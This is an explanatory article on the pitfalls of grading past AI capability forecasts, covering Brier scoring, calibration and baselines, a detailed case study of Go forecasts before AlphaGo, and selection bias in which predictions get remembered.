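# Pitfalls in scoring past forecasts of AI capability

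## How a past forecast becomes a score

A forecast of AI capability is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do and by when. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and members of the public have made such forecasts for decades. Many of the dates have now passed, so other people grade the forecasts, and the grades are used to argue about whether anyone predicted AI's recent progress.

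Graders of past AI forecasts disagree. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website's tally of the loudest public predictions, stood at one hit and four misses in early September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed eighteen months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Both reports can be honest because the graders collected different statements and checked them against different things before doing any arithmetic.

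### From prediction to verdict

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including experts in relevant fields and superforecasters (people who had made very accurate forecasts in past tournaments, usually on world events). One of its 172 questions asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability and the experts 8.6%.

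Scoring past forecasts takes several steps. Someone makes and records a forecast, and someone collects it along with others. A reader decides what its words mean and picks an event or a measurement as the outcome. Someone then scores the forecast against that outcome, pools the score with many others, and explains the total.

Recording forecasts was easy in this tournament because the organisers had designed it around that task. But people made most older predictions about AI informally, with vague targets, and nobody kept track of them, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Language models drafted most of this review for the research organisation RAND, and staff checked it.

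The choice of which forecasts to collect already biases the score. The institute could grade only the 38 questions whose answers were known, which were the ones with short deadlines. A website that looks for attention-getting predictions ends up with forecasts from people whom journalists quote. The Olympiad result counts as a hit on AI Forecast Ledger because the forecast in that collection came from someone who had bet on gold by 2025, while in the other record the same result was close to a total surprise. Something similar happened with FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 and an actual score of 40.7%. Todd, answering a different panel's question in August 2025, had forecast only 32% for the end of 2026.

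The forecast's terms also need definitions. For example, "win a gold medal" could be read to include a system that its builders finished after the contest. The ledger's rule excludes such a system by requiring that the AI exist before the contest and reach the gold cutoff under competition conditions. Forecasters call such written rules resolution criteria, and Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people post forecasts and receive scores, compares them to a legal contract. If two people read a question carefully but interpret it differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a question to avoid. A usable substitute is a question about the country's score in a named report for a named year.

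Resolution is the act of deciding, after the fact, whether the forecast event happened or what value the forecast quantity took. (Weather scientists also use the word for something else. In the guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research it means a forecaster's ability to sort occasions into groups that turn out differently.) An Olympiad has judges and a cutoff. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, has looser edges. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a reported score as, in slightly shortened form,

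$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\; p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here θ is the underlying ability of model *m* at time *t*, *b* is the benchmark, *v* is its version, *p* is the way of prompting the model or running it as an agent, *r* is the computing budget for answering, *j* is the judge or scoring procedure, and ε is error. A forecast that AI will reach 90% on some benchmark by 2027 may specify only *b* and the date. Whoever resolves the forecast fills in the remaining details already knowing the outcome.

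Some forecasts are never scored because their questions can't be resolved. Metaculus marks a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when events overturn one of its assumptions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. It also describes an expert's check of 100 questions resolved by the paper's own automated system, which found four errors. Errors at that rate have little effect on a score based on hundreds of questions, but in a collection of ten famous predictions, resolving one wrongly changes the hit rate by ten percentage points.

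The way graded forecasts are pooled can by itself change the score. The State of AI Report's *Predictions*, the public record of an annual review of the field, lists 69 graded forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The score is 48% if a partial hit counts as zero and 57% if it counts as half a hit. Interpreting the score is a separate problem, because the forecasters may have had a wrong idea of how AI progresses, a sound idea but bad figures to put into it, or bad luck.

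### The Brier score, calibration and baselines

The usual score for probabilities comes from the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had learned to hedge against whatever grading system was in use. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a rule that gave them no reason to. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

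$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10%, and the first two happen. The gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, so the score is (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.01)/3 = 0.10. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for the event happening and for it not happening, which doubles the score to 0.20 and makes the range 0 to 2. Anyone comparing scores across publications should check which version each one uses.

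Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected score under this rule. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.30. The same is true of other rules, including the log score, which penalizes confident misses more heavily.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. When Brier checked one series of 85 rain forecasts, it had rained on only about half of the occasions given a chance of 80% or more. But even a perfectly calibrated forecast can be unhelpful. Anyone who knows that it rains three days in ten can say 30% every day and be perfectly calibrated over the year, but this won't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

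A score therefore needs a baseline, a simple rival forecast to compare it with. Brier's paper includes ten real forecasts that scored 0.19 on the doubled scale, where a constant 30% would have scored 0.42, so that forecaster clearly had some skill. In the three-event example, saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25 against the forecaster's 0.10. Without a baseline, a good score may only mean that the questions were easy. The weather scientists' guide gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Individually, the participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat two baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

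It can take hundreds of events to distinguish a better forecaster from a slightly worse one. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster's Brier score will be lower by 0.01 on average. Chance moves the difference on any single event by about 0.09, so it takes about 340 independent events for the expected advantage to reach two standard errors. The tournament had 38 resolved questions, and only some of them were about AI.

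### What each kind of forecast lacks

The Brier score needs a probability and a yes-or-no outcome. Many forecasts about AI supply neither.

A yes-or-no probability goes straight into the formula. The 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold by 2025 scores 0.95, which is terrible. But one score means little alone, because it can't show whether the forecaster was bad or just unlucky. Events with a true probability of 2.3% happen about one time in 43, and as Bosse and colleagues point out, each question yields only a single draw.

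A quantile forecast gives the dates or values at which the forecaster's probability reaches certain levels, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone might put a milestone (a stated capability whose arrival people forecast) at 10% by 2027, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2060. If the milestone arrives in 2029, the forecast gives no probability for that year, so the scorer has to draw a curve through the three points. A straight line between the first two gives 20%, but other curves give other figures. If the milestone still hasn't arrived in 2036, the median date has passed and there is no arrival date to score. That counts somewhat against the forecast, but it is hard to say how much. When people forecast a number as a range, the problem is often overconfidence. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure of, including one for how AI would rank in a programming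 contest. Their ranges were so narrow that at most half could turn out right, whatever happened.

A survey median has no single forecaster behind it, though the number of respondents makes it look more solid. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and reported a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task. Quite possibly, no respondent held that exact view. The curve comes from fitting a probability distribution to each person's few answers and then merging the distributions. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes both steps as resting on judgement calls.

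A forecast may also lack a clear date. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI systems' time horizons, as measured by the evaluation group METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. For the best 80% time horizon by the end of the year, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, toward the end of the survey, METR added a result for a new model, which nobody who answered in April could have seen.

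A dated scenario can describe events in detail without giving their probabilities. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI progress period by period, with numbers, and called their scenario one of many possible futures. They explained in a follow-up note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people), and that their medians were later. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median when much of the probability is in a long tail of later years, so scoring 2027 as a median misstates their forecast.

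In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, instead estimated how fast the world had moved relative to it. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66% of the predicted pace. Taking predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. By July 2026, new data had moved their headline figure from about 65% to about 75%.

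Remarks made in interviews or on stage usually leave out the most information needed for scoring. AI Forecast Ledger quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The remark gives a deadline but no probability, and it doesn't specify whether "better" means reading scans better or putting radiologists out of work.

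When a prediction comes without a probability, its score depends heavily on the probability the speaker is assumed to have meant. Suppose five such predictions are made and one comes true. If the speakers were certain, their Brier score is 0.80, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time. If each of them meant a 20% chance, the score is 0.16 and the calibration is perfect. A count of hits and misses is the same in both cases. People who think something has a 20% chance seldom say flatly that it will happen, so the speakers behind most emphatic predictions were probably closer to certain, but that is a guess about what they meant.

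### Who uses the record

Planners and governments must decide how much weight to give current forecasts, and past accuracy is one of the few things they can go by. Sarma and colleagues, writing mainly for US policymakers in early 2026, noted that some credible forecasters expected AGI within one to four years, which would make much of the preparation institutions now plan too late unless they drastically sped it up. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the defence news site Defense One, that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. An official who has heard that the most publicised predictions mostly failed will discount such forecasts, but may bring plans forward after hearing instead that nearly everyone underestimated progress.

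Neither official can check the forecasters on AGI itself, which had not arrived when Sarma and colleagues wrote. The officials can check only forecasts of nearer and smaller developments, and Sarma and colleagues warn that someone well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores may be poorly calibrated on a distant, vaguely defined target. The 2022 tournament offers a little evidence on how far accuracy on near-term questions carries over to distant ones. Its participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks to humanity by 2100, so an official who listened only to the most accurate quarter would have heard much the same range of opinion about the long run as from everyone else.

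## How one famous miss is built: computer Go before AlphaGo

The best-known story about experts underestimating AI comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. For decades a good club player could beat the best programs. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. On the tenth anniversary of that match, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo had reached the milestone a decade before many experts thought possible.

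Some experts certainly expected a longer wait, but it is much harder to say how many. Nobody had surveyed them systematically, and much of the story people told in 2016 goes back to one programmer's remark.

### From "maybe" to "experts predicted"

In March 2014 a program called Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda, who had given it a head start of four stones. Alan Levinovitz, reporting for *Wired*, asked the program's author, Rémi Coulom, when a machine would win without a head start. Coulom said maybe ten years, and added that he did not like to make predictions.

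Retellings soon dropped the hedges. The website Big Think, summarising Levinovitz's article, said that experts predicted at least ten more years, although the article had reported one man's guess. DeepMind also wrote "experts" and "at least" when it announced the Fan Hui result in January 2016. Alex Irpan, who had spent two semesters researching the search method behind Go programs, collected some of the coverage the next day. *MIT Technology Review* had a headline about Go falling a decade earlier than expected, while *Wired* named Coulom as its expert. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, published later that year, mentioned the decade without attributing the forecast to anyone. Nearly three years after the Lee match, the blogger Floris den Hengst wrote that most experts had thought the achievement a couple of decades away, roughly double the original estimate.

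Retellings also changed the predicted event. *Wired*'s 2016 article gave Coulom's ten years as the time until machines would beat the best players without a head start. DeepMind's announcement applied the figure to beating one of the world's elite professionals, and its *Nature* paper applied it to beating a professional at all.

These are quite different achievements. Programs had been beating professionals for years with a head start, and in 2009 one beat a top professional without any, on a small board of 9 by 9 lines. Fan Hui held the second-lowest of nine professional grades. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, pointed out that the world champion was considerably stronger than Fan and said he could not yet tell whether the result was as big as the defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Coulom's ten-year forecast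 therefore failed in March 2016, not in January, when newspapers reported that it had. The event he forecast came about eight years early. If the test is beating the top-ranked player, the date is May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses that year for top human-level play.

### The people who expected a long wait

Like Coulom, Piet Hut overestimated how long computers would take to beat humans at Go. In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years, "maybe even longer". In 2016 he told the same reporter that he had been way off, in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. His forecast is the most quotable in the collection, but it is one of the less informative about experts because he was an astrophysicist who liked playing Go, though the reporter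 did describe his view as the prevailing wisdom of the time.

David Levy is a better witness. He had worked on game-playing programs for nearly all his adult life, and his record on chess was excellent. In 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and won. He later predicted that a program would first beat a reigning champion in 1997. In early 2016 he wrote in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that he had been telling anyone who would listen that Go programs would take until about 2035 to reach champion level. He reasoned that strong Go players often can't explain why a position is good, so programmers couldn't get the knowledge from them. Levy wrote this down only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, but his account is probably true, because people seldom invent embarrassing forecasts for themselves.

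A show of hands from June 2012 sounds like stronger evidence than either. The Association for Computing Machinery was celebrating the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, and 33 winners of its Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, were due to attend. During a panel, the moderator asked how long computers would need to master Go. As the story goes, none of the 33 raised a hand for the next ten years.

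The recording of the session doesn't establish that. The moderator put the question first to Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess. Thompson recalled a chess championship around 1980 where everyone but him had been extremely optimistic about when a machine would beat the world champion. His own guess, 2011, was fourteen years too late. After this warning, the audience voted on periods of time, starting with the longest and going down ten years at a time. Nobody explained whether a hand at "90 years" meant within 90 years or about 90 years from now. Some people first raised a hand at 50, which makes sense only if they meant about 50. Others raised one at ten and may have meant within ten, in which case they were right. When the moderator then asked who thought less than ten, only one man in the audience was left, and people laughed at him.

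The vote can't support a claim as exact as "None of 33 Turing Award winners." Nobody counted the hands, and many people never raised one. The vote was open to the whole audience, so the recording gives no separate tally for the laureates. People may also have had different feats in mind, since programs were already beating good amateurs. The audience was still too pessimistic, and these problems don't easily explain the hands raised at 50 years.

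The remaining sources are the researchers whom Conn quoted in January 2016. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that AI researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but had not expected it so soon. Victoria Krakovna said that many experts had not expected it within the next decade. Both spoke after DeepMind had announced the result. Rossi's surprise is good evidence of what she herself had expected. Krakovna was describing what other people had thought, and she may have been relying on the same few remarks as everyone else.

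### The people who did not

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published just before the Lee match, the policy researcher Miles Brundage (2016) wrote that he knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts thought about the future of computer Go. He said the claims of a long wait arguably came from cherry-picked and unscientific polls. He and others had said publicly, well before the announcement, that Coulom's pessimism was unjustified. In 2015 he had also asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved one form of poker, how long a superhuman Go program would take. Bowling said five years at most.

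Brundage also passed on a report from Alex Champandard about a gathering of game-AI specialists a year or so earlier. They had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress in Go. This is a weak claim because it gives no date, and "could speed up" is compatible with almost any. Levy's 2035, Bowling's answer and the specialists' view were all published only after Fan Hui had lost, though Levy, at least, was recalling something that reflected badly on himself.

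Other forecasts were recorded before the result. In August 1997, the year of Hut's hundred-year estimate, Finney (1997) reported the odds from the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, in a mailing list post titled *Re: Computers and games*. Players gave about a 60% chance that a computer would be Go champion before 2020. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have got, and respectable for a question with more than twenty years to run.

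Go programmers of the time seem to have been optimists too. In 1997 Darren Cook asked them and other enthusiasts how long a program would need to reach 1-dan, a strong amateur level. The researcher John Tromp thought the answers too hopeful and offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the bet in December 2010 by four games to none, so on a strict reading he was right, but he lost a rematch to a different program thirteen months later, as *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) recounts.

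In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had helped build Deep Blue, wrote that a world-champion-level Go machine was possible within ten years. He was right about the date but mostly wrong about the method, since he expected brute-force search of the kind Deep Blue used. According to Brundage, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength in 2011 and projected that programs would surpass humans in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off.

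Two other texts from before AlphaGo are harder to grade. A 2012 book on reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error), which den Hengst was surprised to come across, says that such methods could hardly work for Go at present. It identifies the missing piece as a learned estimate of who is winning that is both accurate and quick to compute, which AlphaGo later had. The book was right about what was needed, but it gave no date, so it can't be scored. *Go-bot, go* (2014), by Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, who developed a leading Go program, acknowledges that progress had slowed in the past few years but still says that programs would "eventually" play as well as human grandmasters. It came out in the same year as Coulom's remark, and its writers had comparable expertise, but it was no use to anyone who needed a number.

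The case for optimism became much stronger at the end of 2014, some months after Coulom spoke. Until then the best programs had relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it and counting the wins. In December two researchers in Edinburgh, and ten days later a group at DeepMind, released papers on neural networks that had learned from expert games to predict the next move. DeepMind's network predicted correctly 55% of the time and played decently with no search at all. Irpan thought the obvious remaining task was to combine such a network with tree search while keeping the amount of computation manageable. He therefore found AlphaGo very impressive but not surprising, and thought it unfortunate to cite Coulom's earlier remark without its context. An *MIT Technology Review* article that December described human mastery of the game as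 "about to fall", and American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014) passed the article on to Go players. Thirteen months later the same magazine reported that Go had fallen a decade earlier than expected.

In February 2015 Charles Matthews reported in *Go and AI*, a thread on a Go forum, on a talk that Hassabis had given in Cambridge the evening before. By his account, Hassabis had said that Go would be a solved problem, in AI terms, by about 2016. Most of the replies were sceptical. One regular wrote that solving Go in the strict sense of knowing the correct moves might take 400 years, and that whoever made such statements about 2016 did not know what he was talking about. Matthews answered that the wording was his own and that he was sure Hassabis had meant the level of Deep Blue in chess. On that reading Hassabis was right. He also knew things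 that the forum did not, including that a program in his own laboratory already played at about the level of Matthews, a 3-dan amateur.

### Where the trend was heading

Quotations can be found on either side, so it helps to ask what a person with the public results and a ruler would have predicted. Go is unusually convenient for this. Amateur players rise through grades called dan, and one grade is worth roughly one stone of head start. Professionals have their own nine grades, packed more closely together. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* sets out a way to put everyone on the amateur scale. A first-grade professional counts as 6⅓ dan, every further professional grade adds a third, and a head start of *n* stones is worth *n* − ½. If a program wins with *n* stones against a player of strength *S*, its strength on that occasion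 is therefore about

$$S - (n - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

The same website, computer-go.info, lists the games. In July 2010 a program called Zen beat a fourth-grade professional with a head start of six stones, which works out to 7⅓ − 5½, or about 1.8 dan. In August 2011 it beat a sixth-grade professional with five stones, a result of 3.5 dan. In March 2012 it beat Masaki Takemiya, a ninth-grade professional, with four stones, a result of 5.5 dan. Zen's rank on KGS, an online Go server, rose similarly, from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012.

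Then progress against professionals stalled. Programs still needed a four-stone handicap to beat a 9-dan professional in March 2014, when Crazy Stone beat Yoda, and in March 2015, when DolBaram beat Cho Chikun. Cho gave Crazy Stone three stones that same day and won.

On this scale, a program needs a strength of 6⅔ dan to play Fan Hui evenly and 9 dan to play a 9-dan professional evenly. Each forecast below extends a straight line from Zen's win in July 2010 through the best win over a professional up to the date in the first column.

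| Forecast made in | Stones gained per year since July 2010 | Even with a professional like Fan Hui | Even with a ninth-grade professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | 2.2 | September 2012 | October 2013 |
| March 2014 | 1.0 | May 2015 | September 2017 |
| March 2015 | 0.8 | September 2016 | August 2019 |
| What AlphaGo did | | October 2015 | March 2016 |

The forecast in the first row is much too optimistic, and if anyone had published it, people would now cite it as an example of AI hype. Measured against the trend in the last row, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui about a year early and Lee about three and a half years early. Brundage didn't do this calculation, but guessed that the victory was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule.

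Coulom's forecast of ten years implied that programs would gain about a third of a stone a year to go from 5.5 to 9 dan. That was much slower than the average since 2010, but it was a defensible guess because the programs had gained nothing by this measure in the two years before he spoke.

None of these dates is very reliable. They rest on a handful of single games, and counting only the wins makes the programs look stronger than they were. In June 2012, for example, another professional gave Zen four stones and beat it. The ranks come from rating systems that differ considerably. A world champion is also stronger than an ordinary 9-dan professional, and allowing one more stone for that adds about a year. Even so, a forecaster had to give most of the weight to the recent stall to predict a wait of ten years or more from the results of early 2014.

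The larger problem with this measure is that it tracked the progress of small teams using modest computers. According to computer-go.info, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Brundage found no other Go program of the time that used more than about 36 CPUs. The largest version of Facebook's program used 64 GPUs but only eight CPUs. He estimated that DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two at Facebook.

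DeepMind's tests indicate how much hardware contributed to AlphaGo's strength. The researchers rated many versions of the program on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four and an 800-point lead means winning 99 in 100. More hardware by itself raised AlphaGo from around 2,200 points to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. Brundage estimated that with a single graphics processor, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. New methods were still essential, because versions without AlphaGo's new networks played worse. But a forecaster in 2014 who understood the algorithms perfectly could still have missed the date by failing to guess that a rich company was about to try. Levy said his own forecast was wrong because he had not expected Hassabis to take up Go. The game-AI specialists in Champandard's report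 had seen the possibility but had put no date on it.

People adjusted quickly once the Fan Hui result was public. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), a question on a public forecasting site, opened on 2 February, and by 9 February the crowd had made AlphaGo the favourite. The final forecast of 98% is less impressive than it looks, because the question closed after AlphaGo had won at least two games. Brundage extended the relationship between graphics processors and Elo points to the longer thinking time of the Lee match and found that extra computation alone might be enough to beat Lee. He gave AlphaGo a very good chance.

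### How much of the story survives

"Many experts" is vague enough that Hassabis's sentence may well be true. Coulom and Levy were experts, and both expected it to take at least a decade. Some of the computer scientists in the 2012 audience expected it to take several decades. But a reader will probably take the sentence to describe the whole field, and nobody had measured what the field thought. The research group AI Impacts only began surveying machine-learning researchers in 2016, after Fan Hui had lost.

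Among the numerical forecasts recorded before October 2015, Hut's and Coulom's were much too late. Those of Hsu, Yamashita and Hassabis were right or off by about a year, and players on the Foresight Exchange put the probability on the correct side of 50%. These results shouldn't be turned into a success rate for experts, because the forecasts aren't a representative sample. Hut was in the newspaper because his number was startling, and Yamashita is in Brundage's essay because Brundage was looking for people who had come close.

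Coulom's remark made a good quotation because he had written one of the best Go programs in the world, he had given a round number to a widely read magazine, and the number made the achievement look bigger. Bowling was just as well qualified to comment, but he had given his answer in a conversation at a conference, so a journalist writing on the day of the announcement had no way of finding it.

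## Forecasts that were never made, recorded or remembered

Michael Bowling's forecast about Go is on record only because Brundage later wrote it down. Most expectations about AI have no surviving record, so a list of known forecasts is not a representative sample of what people expected. Some people never stated their expectations, others stated them but nobody recorded them, and in other cases the record was lost or forgotten. For some developments, nobody had any expectation because nobody had thought to ask about them.

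### What drops out of the record

Beliefs that people keep to themselves are the hardest to recover. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that the vast majority of early publications in the field contain no hint of how soon their authors expected human-level machines. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, did write optimistically about this. Muehlhauser thinks it possible that most of their colleagues were more doubtful but had less reason to write about it.

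People can also keep bold views to themselves. In a survey for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts guessed how their own group would answer a question about the timing of digital minds (roughly, computer systems with experiences of their own). The AI research and policy experts guessed, on average, that their group's median answer would be 32%, but it was 50%. Professional pressure may keep such experts from talking about short timelines, or people with short timelines may have been more likely to take the survey.

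Even when two people state opposite views in public, a collector may record only one of them. Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, one collection of AI predictions counted this as a forecast by Kurzweil but not by Kapor. The same collection included answers from people who apparently had to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". Its compilers recorded the first answer as a forecast of 70 years and ignored the other two, so they would have got forecasts of 70 years almost regardless of what the group believed.

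Other forecasts were recorded but went unpublished for years. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College celebrating fifty years of AI research, participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 50 were for "more than fifty years" and another 50 were for "never". Nobody published the results until Müller and Bostrom obtained a selection from the organisers and printed it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). If the experts who now expect superintelligence within a few years are right, four-fifths of those votes were far too pessimistic, but for years people arguing that researchers underestimate AI could not cite them.

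Some forecasts were never made because nobody thought to ask the question. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon wrote that people predict faster trains and overlook aeroplanes. Computer chess is an example from AI. Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world champion within ten years is easy to grade. But many early researchers also believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of intelligence. They seem not to have asked what would follow if a program beat the champion and could do nothing else, which is what happened in 1997.

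### How selection changes a miss rate

Suppose that a share *m* of all forecasts miss. A miss has a chance *a* of getting into the list that people later consult, and a hit has a chance *b*. The share of misses in the list is then

$$\frac{ma}{ma + (1-m)b}$$

The distortion depends only on how likely people are to remember a miss relative to a hit. If 30% of forecasts miss and people are five times as likely to remember a miss as a hit, misses make up 1.5/(1.5 + 0.7), or 68%, of the remembered forecasts. The bias can also make forecasters look better than they were. If hits are five times as likely to be remembered, only 8% of the remembered forecasts are misses.

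A collection of past forecasts can overrepresent misses even if the collector ignores outcomes. In a hypothetical set of 100 forecasts, 20 are bold and 80 are cautious. Sixteen of the bold forecasts and 14 of the cautious ones miss. The collector finds half the bold forecasts, because they were in the news, and one in twenty of the cautious ones. On average, the collection will contain 8.7 misses and 5.3 hits, so 62% of it will be misses, compared with 30% of the full set.

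AI Forecast Ledger is a collection of this kind, since its compilers set out to log the "loudest" predictions. In mid-August 2026 it held 12 forecasts: one hit, four misses and seven still open. The misses were Hinton's remark about radiologists, Dario Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk's about AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce.

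Working backwards with the formula from that 80% miss rate, if a miss was five times as likely as a hit to get into the ledger, the true miss rate among all the forecasts it might have included was 44%. If a miss was ten times as likely, the true miss rate was 29%. Nobody knows the ratio, and five forecasts are very few. A fair sample of five from forecasters who were right half the time would contain at least four misses about 19% of the time. The seven open forecasts may also change the hit rate, because events that happen early get scored first. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates this bias with data from Metaculus. The ledger's 20% hit rate is a fair description of five famous remarks but very weak evidence about experts in general.

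### Why loud forecasts give early dates

AI Impacts gives several reasons why the forecasts people hear about would tend to predict early dates for human-level AI. People are more eager to state a belief when they think others don't share it, which favours extreme views in both directions. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years also has a stronger reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers have a stronger reason to publish that book.

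Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and be counted as forecasters. The others will describe a world without it, and nobody will notice that they have made a forecast too.

Experts' forecasts also have this bias, because people are more likely to enter a field if they think it will soon make major progress. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* therefore suggests that AI researchers' forecasts lean somewhat towards early dates, and that forecasts from those who work on general intelligence lean further.

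To estimate the size of this bias, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. The surveys' median dates ranged from two years earlier than the statements' to 23 years later, and about half were roughly the same. AI Impacts puts the overall difference at about a decade in one place and at less than a decade in another. The groups were small and only loosely matched, so the comparisons are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size.

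A more recent collection leans the same way. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the blogger jessicata graded eleven forecasts about that year, most of them by people well known in AI. Nine were false or mostly false. Eight of those expected too much, and the ninth, the blogger's own, underestimated how well language models would handle a word puzzle. The blogger called the collection a convenience sample and pointed out that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon.

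### Breakthroughs that did not arrive

When a predicted breakthrough happens, journalists look for people who doubted it. The doubters get no credit if it doesn't happen, since there is usually no particular day to report that.

For example, Shannon wrote in the same 1963 article that he did not expect spectacular results from simulating networks of nerve cells "within the next decade or two" unless neurophysiology had a real breakthrough. He was right, and he was more eminent at the time than Simon or Minsky, but theirs are the forecasts from that period that people repeat.

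A more recent case is the 2024 elections, which many commentators feared AI-made misinformation would swamp. In October 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that such fears were overblown. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had made a similar prediction, later reviewed a database of AI use in that year's elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For each of the others, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. Simon and Altay also concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that the predicted outsized effects had not happened.

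All of these sceptics were grading themselves, and the database may have missed many cases. But journalists independently reached a similar conclusion in a report that Michigan Public (2024) carried that December, which found that the feared wave of deceptive deepfakes hadn't really materialised. The people who were right about this have no famous date or headline attached to them, whereas Kapor's name is attached to his side of a bet. None of the ledger's twelve forecasts covers the subject. Kapoor and Narayanan also list similar alarms around the release of the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and LLaMA in 2023, and before the 2020 US election. They found that none of these fears came true.

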